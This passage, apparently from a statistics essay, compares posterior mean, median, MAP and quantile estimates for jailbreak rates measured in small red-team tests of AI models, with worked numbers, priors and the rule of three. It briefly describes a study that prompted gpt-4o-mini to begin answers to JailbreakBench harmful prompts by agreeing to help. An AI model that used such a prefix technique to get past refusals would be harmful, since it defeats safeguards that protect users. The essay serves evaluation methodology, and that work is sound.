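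*A simple improvement on Kerman's approximation to the median* (Lyon, 2026) keeps the same form but replaces a − 1/3 with (a − 1/6)^2/a and b − 1/3 with (b − 1/6)^2/b. This keeps the relative error within 0.212% when a and b are at least 1. For 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, it gives 7.87%, while the exact median is 7.86%.

The improvement matters more with the Jeffreys prior, because a is only 0.5 after a test with no successes. For 0 of 20, the exact median is 1.1%. Kerman's formula gives 0.8%, which is 27% too low, while Lyon's is about 2% too low. An evaluator with a statistics library can compute the exact median instead.

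Kerman has also suggested Beta(1/3,1/3) as a "neutral" prior. With this prior, his formula reduces to s/n, so the raw rate is close to the posterior median. After 1 of 20, the exact median is 5.1% and the raw rate is 5%. The approximation is poor after 0 of 20, where the exact median is about 0.5% and the formula gives zero.

### The long upper tail

The posterior median is the value at which an evaluator should be equally willing to bet that the true rate is higher or lower. This is easy to explain, but an evaluator who publishes a median of 3.2% after 20 failed attempts also believes there is a 50% chance that the figure understates the risk.

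The median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away that probability lies. After 0 of 20, the highest tenth of the posterior consists of rates above 10.4%, which average 14.5%. If the evaluator instead believed these rates averaged 50%, perhaps because an attack that works at all tends to work often, the posterior mean would rise from 4.5% to 8.1%, while the median would stay at 3.2%. For a developer expecting 10,000 such attempts a month, the expected number of successful jailbreaks would rise from 455 to 810, but multiplying the median by 10,000 would give 325 in both cases.

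Statisticians often count this insensitivity as a strength, and Lyon describes the median as more robust than the mean for this reason. Robustness is most valuable when a few observations may be wrong, for example because of a misplaced decimal point. A red-team test records only success or failure, so it has no extreme measurements, and the posterior median gives no extra protection against a mistaken verdict. If a judge wrongly marks one of 20 refusals as a success, the median rises by 4.6 percentage points and the mean by 4.5. The upper tail is the evaluator's own probability that the model is much weaker than the test suggested, not a set of suspect data.

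A better argument for the median is that the evaluator has to assume less about the worst cases. To calculate the mean in the example, the evaluator has to decide whether the worst tenth of cases average 14.5% or 50%, and twenty failed attempts provide little evidence about that. To calculate the median, the evaluator only has to judge that a tenth of the probability lies above 10.4%. This is useful to a reader who wants a typical value, but less useful to whoever has to deal with the successful attacks, because the worst tenth of cases accounts for almost a third of the expected successes under the original posterior and more than 60% under the altered one.

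The draft Reactor Safety Study of 1974, which estimated the chances of serious accidents at American nuclear plants, used medians to summarise its uncertain probabilities. Regulatory staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission (1974) wrote in their review that this introduced an error of about a factor of two "in the optimistic direction". They also thought that the study had overstated the frequency of many kinds of accident. Despite these criticisms, they agreed with its conclusion that the overall risk was very low.

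A small red-team test can produce an error of the same size. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 2.4% and a posterior median of 1.1%, a ratio of slightly more than two. With the uniform prior, the ratio is 1.4.

Reactor studies still customarily used medians when Lewis (1985) objected, in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, that analysts could not correctly add medians across accident sequences or reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now tells plant operators to use means when they first compare calculated risks with its guidelines. Under those guidelines, for example, a change to a plant has a very small effect if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC says it chose the mean because of how it developed the guidelines, and does not argue that means are better in general.

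Suppose a developer will release an AI model only if its jailbreak rate is below 4%, and the model resists all 20 jailbreak attempts in a test. The model passes if the developer uses the posterior median but fails if the developer uses the posterior mean. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore say which estimate to compare with it.

### When underestimates cost more

Absolute error, like squared error, treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, consider this unsuitable for many industrial decisions. In their example, a light-bulb maker estimates the share of bulbs that will last two years, then discards the batch, sells it at a discount or releases it with the usual guarantee. If the maker estimates 75% but only 2.1% would last, it releases a terrible batch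 and may damage its reputation. That could cost far more than estimating 10% when 60% would last, which leads the maker to sell good bulbs too cheaply.

The corresponding mistakes with a jailbreak rate are to release a model with weak safeguards because the estimate was too low, or to delay it, or make it refuse harmless requests, because the estimate was too high. Let C1 be the cost of each percentage point of underestimation and C2 the cost of each point of overestimation. The loss is then

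- C1 × (p − r) when the report is too low
- C2 × (r − p) when the report is too high

The earlier argument needs only a small change. Raising r by d saves C1 × d if the true rate is above r, and costs C2 × d if it is below. The gain and the loss balance when

C1 × P(p > r) = C2 × P(p < r)

Since the two probabilities add up to one, this means

P(p < r) = C1/(C1 + C2)

The best report is therefore a quantile of the posterior, the value below which p lies with a chosen probability. Equal costs give the median. If underestimates cost three times as much as overestimates, the evaluator should report the 75th percentile. With no successes and a uniform prior, the formula is

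r = 1 − (C2/(C1 + C2))^(1/(n + 1))

For 20 attempts and costs of 3 to 1, this is 1 − 0.25^(1/21), or 6.4%.

| Cost of underestimates to overestimates | Percentile to report | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 13.3% | 20.7% |

Costs like these can come from an ordinary planning decision. Suppose the developer expecting 10,000 attempts a month has to book reviewers in advance to deal with the successful ones. Each unused booking wastes $20, and each success without a booking costs an extra $60 in emergency work. That is a cost ratio of 3 to 1, so after 0 of 20 the developer should book for a rate of 6.4%, or about 639 successes. The expected number of successes is still 455. The extra bookings are worth paying for because running short costs more than having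 reviewers to spare. (The monthly count would also vary by chance around 10,000 × p, but by much less than the uncertainty about p itself.)

A reader can also apply the quantile rule in reverse, by finding a published estimate's percentile in the posterior and working out which cost ratio would justify it. After 0 of 20, the posterior mean of 4.5% is the 62nd percentile, so an evaluator who reports it acts as if underestimates were about 1.7 times as costly as overestimates. After 1 of 20, the mean is the 58th percentile and the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. Reporting the mean is therefore somewhat cautious, but the amount of caution comes from the shape of the posterior and not from any decision about costs.

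The raw rate looks worse. After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, it is the 28th percentile of the posterior, which would be the right choice if overestimates were about 2.5 times as bad as underestimates. After 0 in 20, reporting 0% would be best only if underestimates didn't matter. Concern about missing dangerous weaknesses is therefore not a reason to publish the raw rate, though an evaluator may have other reasons.

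Keller and colleagues similarly criticize a common engineering shortcut, which averages over the uncertainty first and then reads the answer off the combined distribution. They show that this is equivalent to Bayes estimation with a cost function that the decision-maker never chose. They accept that the true costs are often unknown, and suggest a simple substitute that shares their main features. The weighted absolute loss is easy to use as such a substitute because the evaluator has to supply only one ratio. However, changing that ratio from 3:1 to 19:1 more than doubles the reported rate after 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials.

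Readers also need to know the ratio so they can tell whether the estimate is a typical value or an upper limit. At 19 to 1, the 13.3% in the table is also the upper limit of a one-sided 95% credible interval, close to the 15% that the "rule of three" gives by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. A reader who took 13.3% for a typical value would think the model about four times as easy to jailbreak as the median suggests.

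High quantiles also depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with 1 success in 20 attempts has the same raw rate as one with 10 in 200, but the 95th percentile is about 20.7% for the first and 8.3% for the second. The median falls much less, from 7.9% to 5.3%. A developer whose evaluator reports the 95th percentile therefore has a good reason to pay for a longer test. In a table that compares models, however, a briefly tested model could look much weaker than an equally robust one tested with more attempts.

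### Scoring against outcomes

So far the loss has compared the reported rate with the true rate, which nobody observes. In practice, an evaluator might check the reported rate against the outcomes of further attempts. Absolute error gives bad results if the comparison is with single attempts.

Record the next attempt as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let m be the probability of success, which is the posterior mean. The error is 1 − r after a success and r after a failure, so the expected absolute error is

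m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r = m + r(1 − 2m)

This expected error is a straight line in r. The line slopes upward when m is below one half, so the best report is 0%, and downward when m is above one half, so the best report is 100%. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, an evaluator therefore minimizes expected error by reporting 0%, which amounts to claiming that the model can't be jailbroken. The expected error is 0.045 for that report, 0.075 for the posterior median and 0.087 for the posterior mean.

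More data would not help. The weakest model in Gray Swan's November contest had a break rate of 11.4% per message. An evaluator who knew that rate exactly and reported it would have an average absolute error of 0.202 per message, compared with 0.114 for one who reported 0%. Reporting 0% would also give the smaller error for every other model in the contest, since all of them had lower break rates.

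The median still minimizes expected absolute error here, but it is the median of the next outcome, not of p. An outcome that is 0 with probability 95% has a median of 0. In Gneiting's simulation of asset prices, the informed forecaster could beat the constant forecast on absolute error by switching from the mean to the median, which cut the average error to 0.86. This works for prices, which can take any positive value, but when the only outcomes are 0 and 1, switching to the median means reporting 0% or 100%.

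Penalizing underestimates more than overestimates doesn't solve the problem either. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the best report against a single outcome is still 0% when underestimates are penalized 19 times as heavily as overestimates. Once the ratio passes 21 to 1, the best report jumps to 100%.

Squared error does not have this defect. Its expected value against a single outcome is (r − m)^2 + m(1 − m), which is smallest at r = m, so the posterior mean is the best report whether it is compared with the true rate or with one attempt. The posterior mean is also the best report under the logarithmic score. An evaluator who wants to check published rates one attempt at a time should use squared error or the logarithmic score.

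If the reported rate is judged by its absolute error against the raw rate in a second batch of attempts, the best report is close to the posterior median of p only when that batch is large. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, the probability that k further attempts all fail is 21/(21 + k). With a second batch of 20 this is 51%, so the median result is no successes and the best report is 0%. With a second batch of 200, the median result is 6 successes and the best report is 3.0%. As the second batch grows, the best report approaches the posterior median of 3.2%.

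## All-or-nothing error and the MAP estimate

Under squared or absolute error, a report of 5% costs more when the true rate is 40% than when it is 8%. All-or-nothing error can treat the two mistakes as equally bad. The evaluator chooses a tolerance c, and the loss is

- 0 if the report r lies within c of the true rate p
- 1 if it lies further away

All-or-nothing loss selects the posterior mode, or MAP, only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, though textbooks commonly state the result without this condition. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials with a uniform prior, the MAP is 0%, but any tolerance that an evaluator might choose gives a different estimate.

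### The most probable window

The expected loss is the probability that p falls outside the window around the report:

expected loss of r = 1 − P(r − c ≤ p ≤ r + c)

The evaluator should therefore report the midpoint of the window of width 2c that holds the most posterior probability. Gneiting gives this as the rigorous version of the usual claim about the mode.

After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the posterior density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the best window of width 2c runs from 0 to 2c. Moving it right would replace more probable rates with less probable ones, and moving it left would include negative rates, which are impossible. The best report is the window's midpoint, c, which is 1% for a tolerance of one percentage point and 5% for a tolerance of five. The tolerance covers the true rate with probability 1 − (1 − 2c)^21.

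After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, the posterior density peaks at 5%, and the best window has equal density at both ends. The density falls more slowly to the right of the peak, so the window's midpoint is slightly above 5%.

| Tolerance | Best report, 0 in 20 | Chance it is right | Best report, 1 in 20 | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 99% | 10.3% | 94% |
| 5 points | 5% | 89% | 6.5% | 67% |
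| 1 point | 1% | 35% | 5.1% | 16% |
| 0.1 points | 0.1% | 4% | 5.0% | 2% |
| Shrinking to zero | 0% (MAP) | Shrinking to zero | 5% (MAP) | Shrinking to zero |

After a test with no successes, the best report depends only on the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the best report is 5% after both 20 and 2,000 failed attempts, so a reader who saw only that figure would learn nothing about the model. The choice hardly matters in the longer test, because any report between 0% and 5% is almost certain to be within five points of the true rate.

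The MAP has a different problem, which is that every report becomes almost certain to be wrong as the tolerance shrinks. Reports then differ in expected loss only by their tiny remaining chances of being right. At zero tolerance, every report has an expected loss of 1, because no single value of a continuous quantity has positive probability, so the loss no longer favours any of them. *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* (Pereyra, 2016) describes the limiting loss as "very difficult to motivate" for continuous quantities. It is hard to think of an evaluator who would value a report within 0.001 points of the truth but not care whether a wrong one was off by one point or by fifty.

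### Tolerance as a factor

An evaluator might instead count a report as right if it is within a factor of two of the truth, so a report of 2% would be right for any true rate between 1% and 4%. Gneiting discusses a loss of this kind from survival analysis, where the best report comes from the most probable window for the logarithm of a patient's lifetime.

With a tolerance of a factor of two, the best report after 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials is 4.4%, which has a 48% chance of being right. A report of 0% has no chance, because no positive rate is within a factor of two of zero. As the factor shrinks towards one, the best report approaches 1/21, or 4.8%, which is higher than the posterior mean. After 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, the best report is 8.7% for a factor of two and approaches 9.5% as the factor shrinks towards one.

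The limit changes because a density measures probability per unit of some scale, and a logarithmic scale stretches the region near zero, which lowers the density there. The limit is different again on the log-odds scale, where the posterior with a uniform prior on p peaks at p = (s + 1)/(n + 2), the posterior mean of p. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that posterior modes generally depend on the parameterization, and the MAP also shifts when the question concerns the chance of a break in many attempts instead of one. An evaluator who uses all-or-nothing error to justify reporting 0% therefore also has to justify measuring the tolerance in percentage points.

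### A counterexample to the textbook limit

Many texts, including *The Bayesian Way*, derive the posterior mode by letting the window in all-or-nothing error shrink to zero. Bassett and Deride (2018) showed in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that this derivation can fail, even for a continuous density with a single highest point.

The density has a sharp peak of height 1 at zero, where it follows the curve 1 − √|2x|. It also has infinitely many blocks, near 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nearly vertical sides and flat tops. The kth block is 1/2^k wide and 1 − 1/2^k high, so each block is thinner and taller than the one before, but none reaches a height of 1, and the MAP is therefore 0.

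A window 1/16 wide centred on zero holds a probability of only 0.052, because the density falls steeply on either side of the peak. The fourth block is 1/16 wide and 15/16 high, and a window placed over it holds 0.058, so the best report is about 4. For a window 1/64 wide, the best report is on the sixth block, near 6. However narrow the window becomes, it holds more probability over some distant block than over the peak. As the window narrows, the best report therefore grows without limit, while the MAP stays at zero.

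The textbook argument relies on dividing the probability in the window by the window's width. As the window shrinks, this ratio approaches the density at almost every point. But it can do so faster at some points than at others, so its highest point need not approach the density's highest point.

Bassett and Deride repair the claim by requiring that, for some height, the values where the density exceeds that height form a bounded set containing an interval. Under this condition, the best reports can only converge to a MAP. Every density with a single peak meets the condition. The counterexample fails it because infinitely many blocks rise above any height below 1, and none rise above 1.

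The Beta posteriors for jailbreak rates all meet the condition. A rate lies between 0 and 1, so the set is always bounded, which leaves no room for blocks like those in the counterexample. Bassett and Deride also allow a density to be infinite at a point, as it is at zero under the Jeffreys prior when no attempt succeeds. An evaluator can therefore rely on the limit if the tolerance is close to zero.

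### The raw rate as a MAP

With a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The slope of its logarithm is

s/p − (n − s)/(1 − p)

which is zero at p = s/n. If no attempt succeeds, the density falls all the way from p = 0, and the highest point is again s/n. A published raw rate is therefore always a MAP under this prior.

The match depends on the prior. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the MAP is

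(a + s − 1)/(a + b + n − 2)

as long as a + s and b + n − s are both above 1. For the Jeffreys prior this becomes (s − 1/2)/(n − 1), which gives 2.6% after 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, about half the raw rate. The posterior mean under the same prior is 7.1%. The Jeffreys prior is highest at 0 and 1, so it pushes the MAP towards zero, but its own mean is 50%, so it pulls the posterior mean upward.

After 0 of 20, the density under the Jeffreys prior is proportional to (1 − p)^19.5 / √p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. The MAP is therefore 0%, even though rates below 0.1% account for only 16% of the posterior probability. A Beta(2,2) prior, which gives somewhat more weight to rates near 50%, moves the MAP above zero. The MAP is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), the same as the uniform-prior mean, so an evaluator could report 4.5% after 0 of 20 and correctly call it a MAP.

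The raw rate has a stronger justification than being the MAP estimate. Under squared error divided by p(1 − p), it is the exact Bayes estimate for a uniform prior, and its risk is 1/n at every true rate. UCLA's *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 2.11* use these two facts to prove that no other method has a lower worst-case risk under that loss. A method with a lower worst-case risk would have a risk below 1/n at every rate, so its average risk under the uniform prior would also be below 1/n. This is impossible because the raw rate has the lowest average risk under that prior.

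Pereyra found a loss for which the MAP is an exact Bayes estimate instead of a limit. Let φ be minus the logarithm of the posterior density, and suppose that φ is convex. The loss is

φ(r) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(r − p)

This is a Bregman loss with the report r and the true rate p swapped. The posterior average of φ′(p) equals the density at the lower end of the range minus the density at the upper end. If the density is zero at both ends, the only part of the average loss that depends on r is φ(r), which is smallest where the density is highest.

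Pereyra's theorem covers quantities that can take any real value, but the calculation also works for a rate after 1 jailbreak in 20 trials, where the best report is 5%. It fails after 0 in 20, when the density at p = 0 is 21 and the expected loss is −20 ln(1 − r) − 21r plus a constant. The expected loss is smallest at r = 1/21, or 4.8%, so this loss does not justify reporting 0%.

A more general objection is that the loss depends on the posterior and so can change with the test results. Pereyra acknowledges that this is controversial, but argues that the statistician is only deciding how to summarise a posterior, and may reasonably do so after seeing it. The argument comes from image restoration, where a posterior can cover more than a million unknowns and finding its peak is far quicker than averaging over it. An evaluator with one jailbreak rate can calculate either the MAP estimate or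 the posterior mean from a one-line formula.

### No general loss for the mode

A loss elicits a feature of a distribution if reporting that feature uniquely minimizes the expected loss for every distribution in some class. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median when the median is unique. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss elicits the mode if the class allows any density. His proof used tall, thin spikes in the density, which can put the mode almost anywhere while holding very little probability.

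One could object that real posteriors rarely have such spikes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, closed that gap by proving the same result for continuous densities with only one local maximum. The main steps of their argument, with jailbreak rates as the example, are:

1. Take a density that is almost flat between 10% and 30% and close to zero elsewhere, with a very slight peak at 15%. A loss that elicits the mode must make 15% the best report.
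2. Move the slight peak to 25%. The best report must now be 25%.
3. Flatten both densities further. They approach the same uniform distribution, so under that distribution the two reports must have equal expected losses.
4. The same reasoning applies to other pairs of reports and other intervals. It forces the loss to be the same for every report, except on sets of outcomes that have zero probability. Such a loss can't select anything.

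The proof requires a class of distributions that can approximate a uniform distribution on any interval. The Beta family cannot do this, since no Beta distribution is flat between 10% and 30% and close to zero elsewhere. In fact, squared error divided by p(1 − p) selects the mode of any Beta posterior that peaks between 0 and 1, for the same reason that it selects the raw rate under a uniform prior.

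This stops working when the evaluator mixes two Beta distributions. Suppose the posterior is half Beta(2,20) and half Beta(11,11), perhaps because the evaluator is unsure whether the attack is of a weak or strong type. The mode is still 5%, but the estimate that minimizes the weighted loss is 12.2%.

Some features that no loss elicits directly can still be computed from features that losses do elicit. For example, the variance follows from the means of p and p^2. Dearborn and Frongillo (2020), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode cannot be computed this way either. No finite set of reasonably well-behaved features determines it for every smooth, bounded density, or even for every mixture of normal distributions.

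The nearest substitute is a tolerance loss with a small c, which is why *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) describes the mode as "asymptotically" elicitable. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that the tolerance loss is essentially the only loss that selects the midpoint of the most probable window.

A small tolerance also causes trouble when the evaluator has random samples from a distribution but no formula for it, as often happens with more complicated models. Dearborn and Frongillo discuss a simulation in which Heinrich drew samples from a density with two peaks of different heights and looked for the window that contained the most samples. For each of the six window sizes he tried, the window's midpoint was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. The success rate was even lower for the narrowest windows, which contain few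 samples.

### Grades and counts

All-or-nothing error makes more sense when the evaluator has to choose from a list. Suppose a safety label has three grades, for jailbreak rates below 1%, between 1% and 5%, and above 5%, and every wrong grade is equally bad. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, with a uniform prior, the three grades have probabilities of 19%, 47% and 34%. The evaluator should choose the middle grade, even though the MAP of 0% falls in the first. If too lenient a grade is worse than too harsh a one, the evaluator needs a different loss.

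All-or-nothing loss also suits whole numbers, because an exact guess has a nonzero probability of being right. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* points out that for counts, any tolerance below one half gives the mode exactly, so there is no need to take the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

Longjohn and colleagues used the mode this way in a study of refusals. They gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse, and told it to begin each answer with a sentence agreeing to help. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so each prompt has one fixed answer. The model refused 98 of the 100 prompts.

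They then drew 50 random answers to each prompt and used the Jeffreys prior to calculate a posterior for its refusal probability. From these posteriors they calculated the distribution of the number of prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The most probable number was 94. The model would therefore occasionally answer some prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. The results also suggested that there was at least one prompt the model almost never refused, which can't be inferred from a count of 94.

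Part of the gap between 98 and 94 may come from the number of answers per prompt. Under the Jeffreys prior, a prompt that the model refused in all 50 answers has a 98% probability of passing the 95% threshold. If the model refused 98 prompts every time and the other two clearly failed, the most probable count of passing prompts would be 96. With only ten answers per prompt, a prompt that the model refused every time has a 69% probability of passing, and if the model refused all 100 prompts every time, the most probable count would be 70. Longjohn and colleagues also found that ten answers per prompt shifted probability towards lower counts.

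The mode is a reasonable summary of this count, but the mean or median would have been almost the same. The count is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes, one for each prompt, and the mode and median of any such sum are both within one of its mean.

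## Zero or few successes: when the choice of estimate matters

With a uniform prior, and when most attempts fail, the three estimates of a jailbreak rate are approximately

- posterior mean: (s + 1)/n
- posterior median: (s + 2/3)/n
- MAP: s/n

These versions leave out the small constants in the denominators of the earlier formulas, which matter little in a long test. Using the mean instead of the MAP therefore amounts to adding at most one success to the test's count.

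| Result | Mean | Median | MAP | Mean minus MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 5 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 0% | 14.3 points |
| 0 in 20 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 4.5 points |
| 1 in 20 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 5% | 4.1 points |
| 1 in 50 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| 10 in 200 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5% | 0.4 points |

The gap between the estimates in percentage points shrinks as attempts increase, but their ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. After one success, the mean is nearly twice the MAP, whether the test had 50 attempts (3.8% against 2%) or 5,000 (0.04% against 0.02%). After ten successes in 200 attempts, the mean is only 9% higher.

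Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, expresses the same effect as a probability. After 1 success in 3 trials, the uniform prior gives a 59% probability that the true rate exceeds the raw rate. This probability rises towards 74% as trials are added without further successes, so more trials alone don't centre the posterior on the raw rate.

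With no successes, the mean is 1.40 times the median after 20 attempts and 1.44 times after 200. The ratio stays near 1.44 as the number of attempts, n, grows, because the mean approaches 1/n and the median approaches 0.69/n. The gap between them shrinks from 1.3 percentage points after 20 attempts to 0.015 after 2,000. Even so, after 2,000 attempts with no successes, a developer who expects 10,000 attempts a month would plan for 5.0 successes using the mean or 3.5 using the median.

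### The cost of the wrong estimate

Under squared error, the posterior mean, m, has the lowest possible expected loss, which equals the posterior variance. Publishing the median or the MAP instead adds the squared distance between that estimate and m. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* gives the variance as m(1 − m)/(n + 3), or 0.00189 after 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials. The median is 1.30 percentage points below the mean, which adds 0.00017 to the expected loss, a 9% increase. The MAP is 4.55 points below the mean and adds 0.00207, a 110% increase.

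The table shows the extra expected loss, as a percentage of the minimum, for this test and two others.

| Result | Squared error: median | Squared error: MAP | Absolute error: mean | Absolute error: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 9% | 110% | 5% | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 4% | 47% | 2% | 13% |
| 10 in 200 | 1% | 8% | under 1% | 2% |

An evaluator who can't decide between squared and absolute error loses little by picking either the mean or the median. Reporting the raw rate after a test with no successes increases the loss much more. Under squared error, reporting 0% adds (n + 3)/(n + 1) times the minimum loss, so the total is always more than double the minimum, although both are negligible after thousands of failures.

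0% is not a good report under all-or-nothing error either. After 0 in 20, the median is more likely than the MAP to be within the tolerance, whatever tolerance the evaluator chooses. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the median has a 22% chance of being within it and the MAP has a 19% chance. With five points, the chances are 84% for the median and 66% for the MAP.

The choice of prior can matter more than the choice between mean and median. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 4.5%. Switching to the Jeffreys prior lowers the mean to 2.4%, while keeping the uniform prior and reporting the median gives 3.2%.

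### The rule of three

Medical researchers faced the same problem with surgical complications and drug reactions that had not yet occurred. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", which popularised the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence limit for its probability.

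The limit is the rate at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 20 attempts, the rule gives a limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 13.9%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it while some were claiming zero mortality from keyhole operations.

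An evaluator can also use the equation to plan a test. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at this confidence level requires 299 failed attempts in a row. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a stopping rule of this kind, which lets a tester declare the rate practically zero after enough consecutive failed attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well below the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of resisting all 299 attempts, so it would usually fail the test.

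Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result of no successes favours a safe model over a slightly less safe one, which an upper limit does not show. The ratio is the probability of the result under one jailbreak rate divided by its probability under another. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, a result of no successes favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

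The same calculation for 20 attempts shows why a single success changes the estimates so much. No successes in 20 favours 0.5% over 1% by 1.1 to 1, while one success favours 1% over 0.5% by 1.8 to 1. Kaur gives a formula for the jailbreak rate at which the two results are equally strong evidence, which is about 3.5% for 20 attempts. One success is stronger evidence than a clean test for models below that rate, but weaker for models above it, where a clean test is more surprising.

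Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct a common misuse of the rule, which is to take 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a second test of the same large size. The rule limits the underlying rate, and the number of events also varies by chance around that rate. With a uniform prior, the probability of j successes in the second test is about (1/2)^(j + 1), so the chance of three or fewer is 93.75% and the chance of four or fewer is 96.9%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

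### Priors after zero successes

After 0 successes in 20 trials, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 13.3%, almost the same as the rule of three. According to Tuyl and colleagues, only one other common "noninformative" prior agrees with the rule. The table compares several priors for the same 20 failures.

| Prior | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 4.5% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
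| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5,0.5) | 2.4% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3,1/3) | 1.6% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Beta(1,19), with a mean of 5% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Half on "never works", half uniform | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Switching from the uniform prior to Kerman's neutral prior lowers the 95th percentile about as much as another 20 failed attempts would. A developer could therefore halve its published upper limit without running more tests. The bottom row uses the same prior as Haldane's calculation for scientific laws. With that prior, the probability that the attack never works is more than 95%, so even the 95th percentile is zero. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes another way to give a rate of exactly zero some prior probability.

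These differences have led to a dispute about which prior should be the default. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior. Kerman reports that in *A Comparison of BayesLaplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008) they criticized priors with a or b below 1, especially those close to 0, because such priors can influence the posterior too strongly. With the extreme prior Beta(0.01,0.01), for example, an evaluator would be 87% sure after a single failed attempt that the jailbreak rate is below one in a million.

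Kerman replies that the uniform prior also has a strong influence, because it pulls the estimate towards 50%. He accepts that no default prior can settle the case of zero events. The data then give no evidence that the rate is above zero, so that evidence has to come from the prior. After one success in 40 trials, the probability that the true rate exceeds the raw rate is 73% with the uniform prior, 57% with Jeffreys and 51% with his neutral prior. These figures are a reasonable argument for the neutral prior if the evaluator wants the raw rate to be a typical value, but the argument doesn't apply after zero successes.

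Winkler, Smith and Fryback reject the search for a default prior in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Every symmetric prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which is absurd for most rare events. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. With a prior centred on the old rate, Winkler and colleagues get a posterior mean of 0.022% and a 95th percentile of 0.11%.

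For a jailbreak test, the corresponding information would be an earlier model's rate. A Beta(1,19) prior counts roughly as much as 20 earlier attempts with one success. If the earlier test was much longer, Kerman advises weighting it as if it were smaller, since conditions differ between trials. That seems sensible for AI models too, because a new training run can change how a model responds to an old attack.

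Informative priors are harder to specify than they look. In one of Kerman's examples, a statistician wants a Beta prior with a mean of 0.143% and a 95th percentile five times as high. Two different priors meet both conditions, but one carries as much weight as data from about 29 patients and the other as much as data from about 157. A developer testing its own model also has an interest in choosing a prior that makes the model look safe. Outside readers can discount such a prior only if the developer publishes it along with the counts.

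Winkler and colleagues also show how a cautious estimate can mislead. Casey, a co-author's newborn daughter, tested positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders that had already given about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive.

- The raw false-positive rate of 0% made it certain that she had the disorder.
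- The rule of three put the false-positive rate at up to 0.023%, which made her chance of having the disorder less than 2%.
- The posterior mean, with a prior based on expert advice, was 1 in 14,000, which made it 5.3%.

The rule of three gives a cautiously high estimate of the false-positive rate, but here a high rate makes the disease look less likely. Winkler and colleagues used the posterior mean because they needed the probability that this one result was a false positive. The posterior median would have given 7.5%.

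The same thing can happen when a developer uses a jailbreak rate in a later calculation. Suppose an old model resisted 20 attempts and the developer reports the 95th percentile, 13.3%, to be safe. If the jailbreak rate with a new filter is 2%, the developer could say that the filter cut the rate by 85%, even though the old model's rate may already have been 2% or lower.

### Rankings that reverse

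Models that faced different numbers of attempts can change places when the evaluator switches estimates, as two pairs of hypothetical models show.

| Model | Result | MAP | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 5 | 0% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
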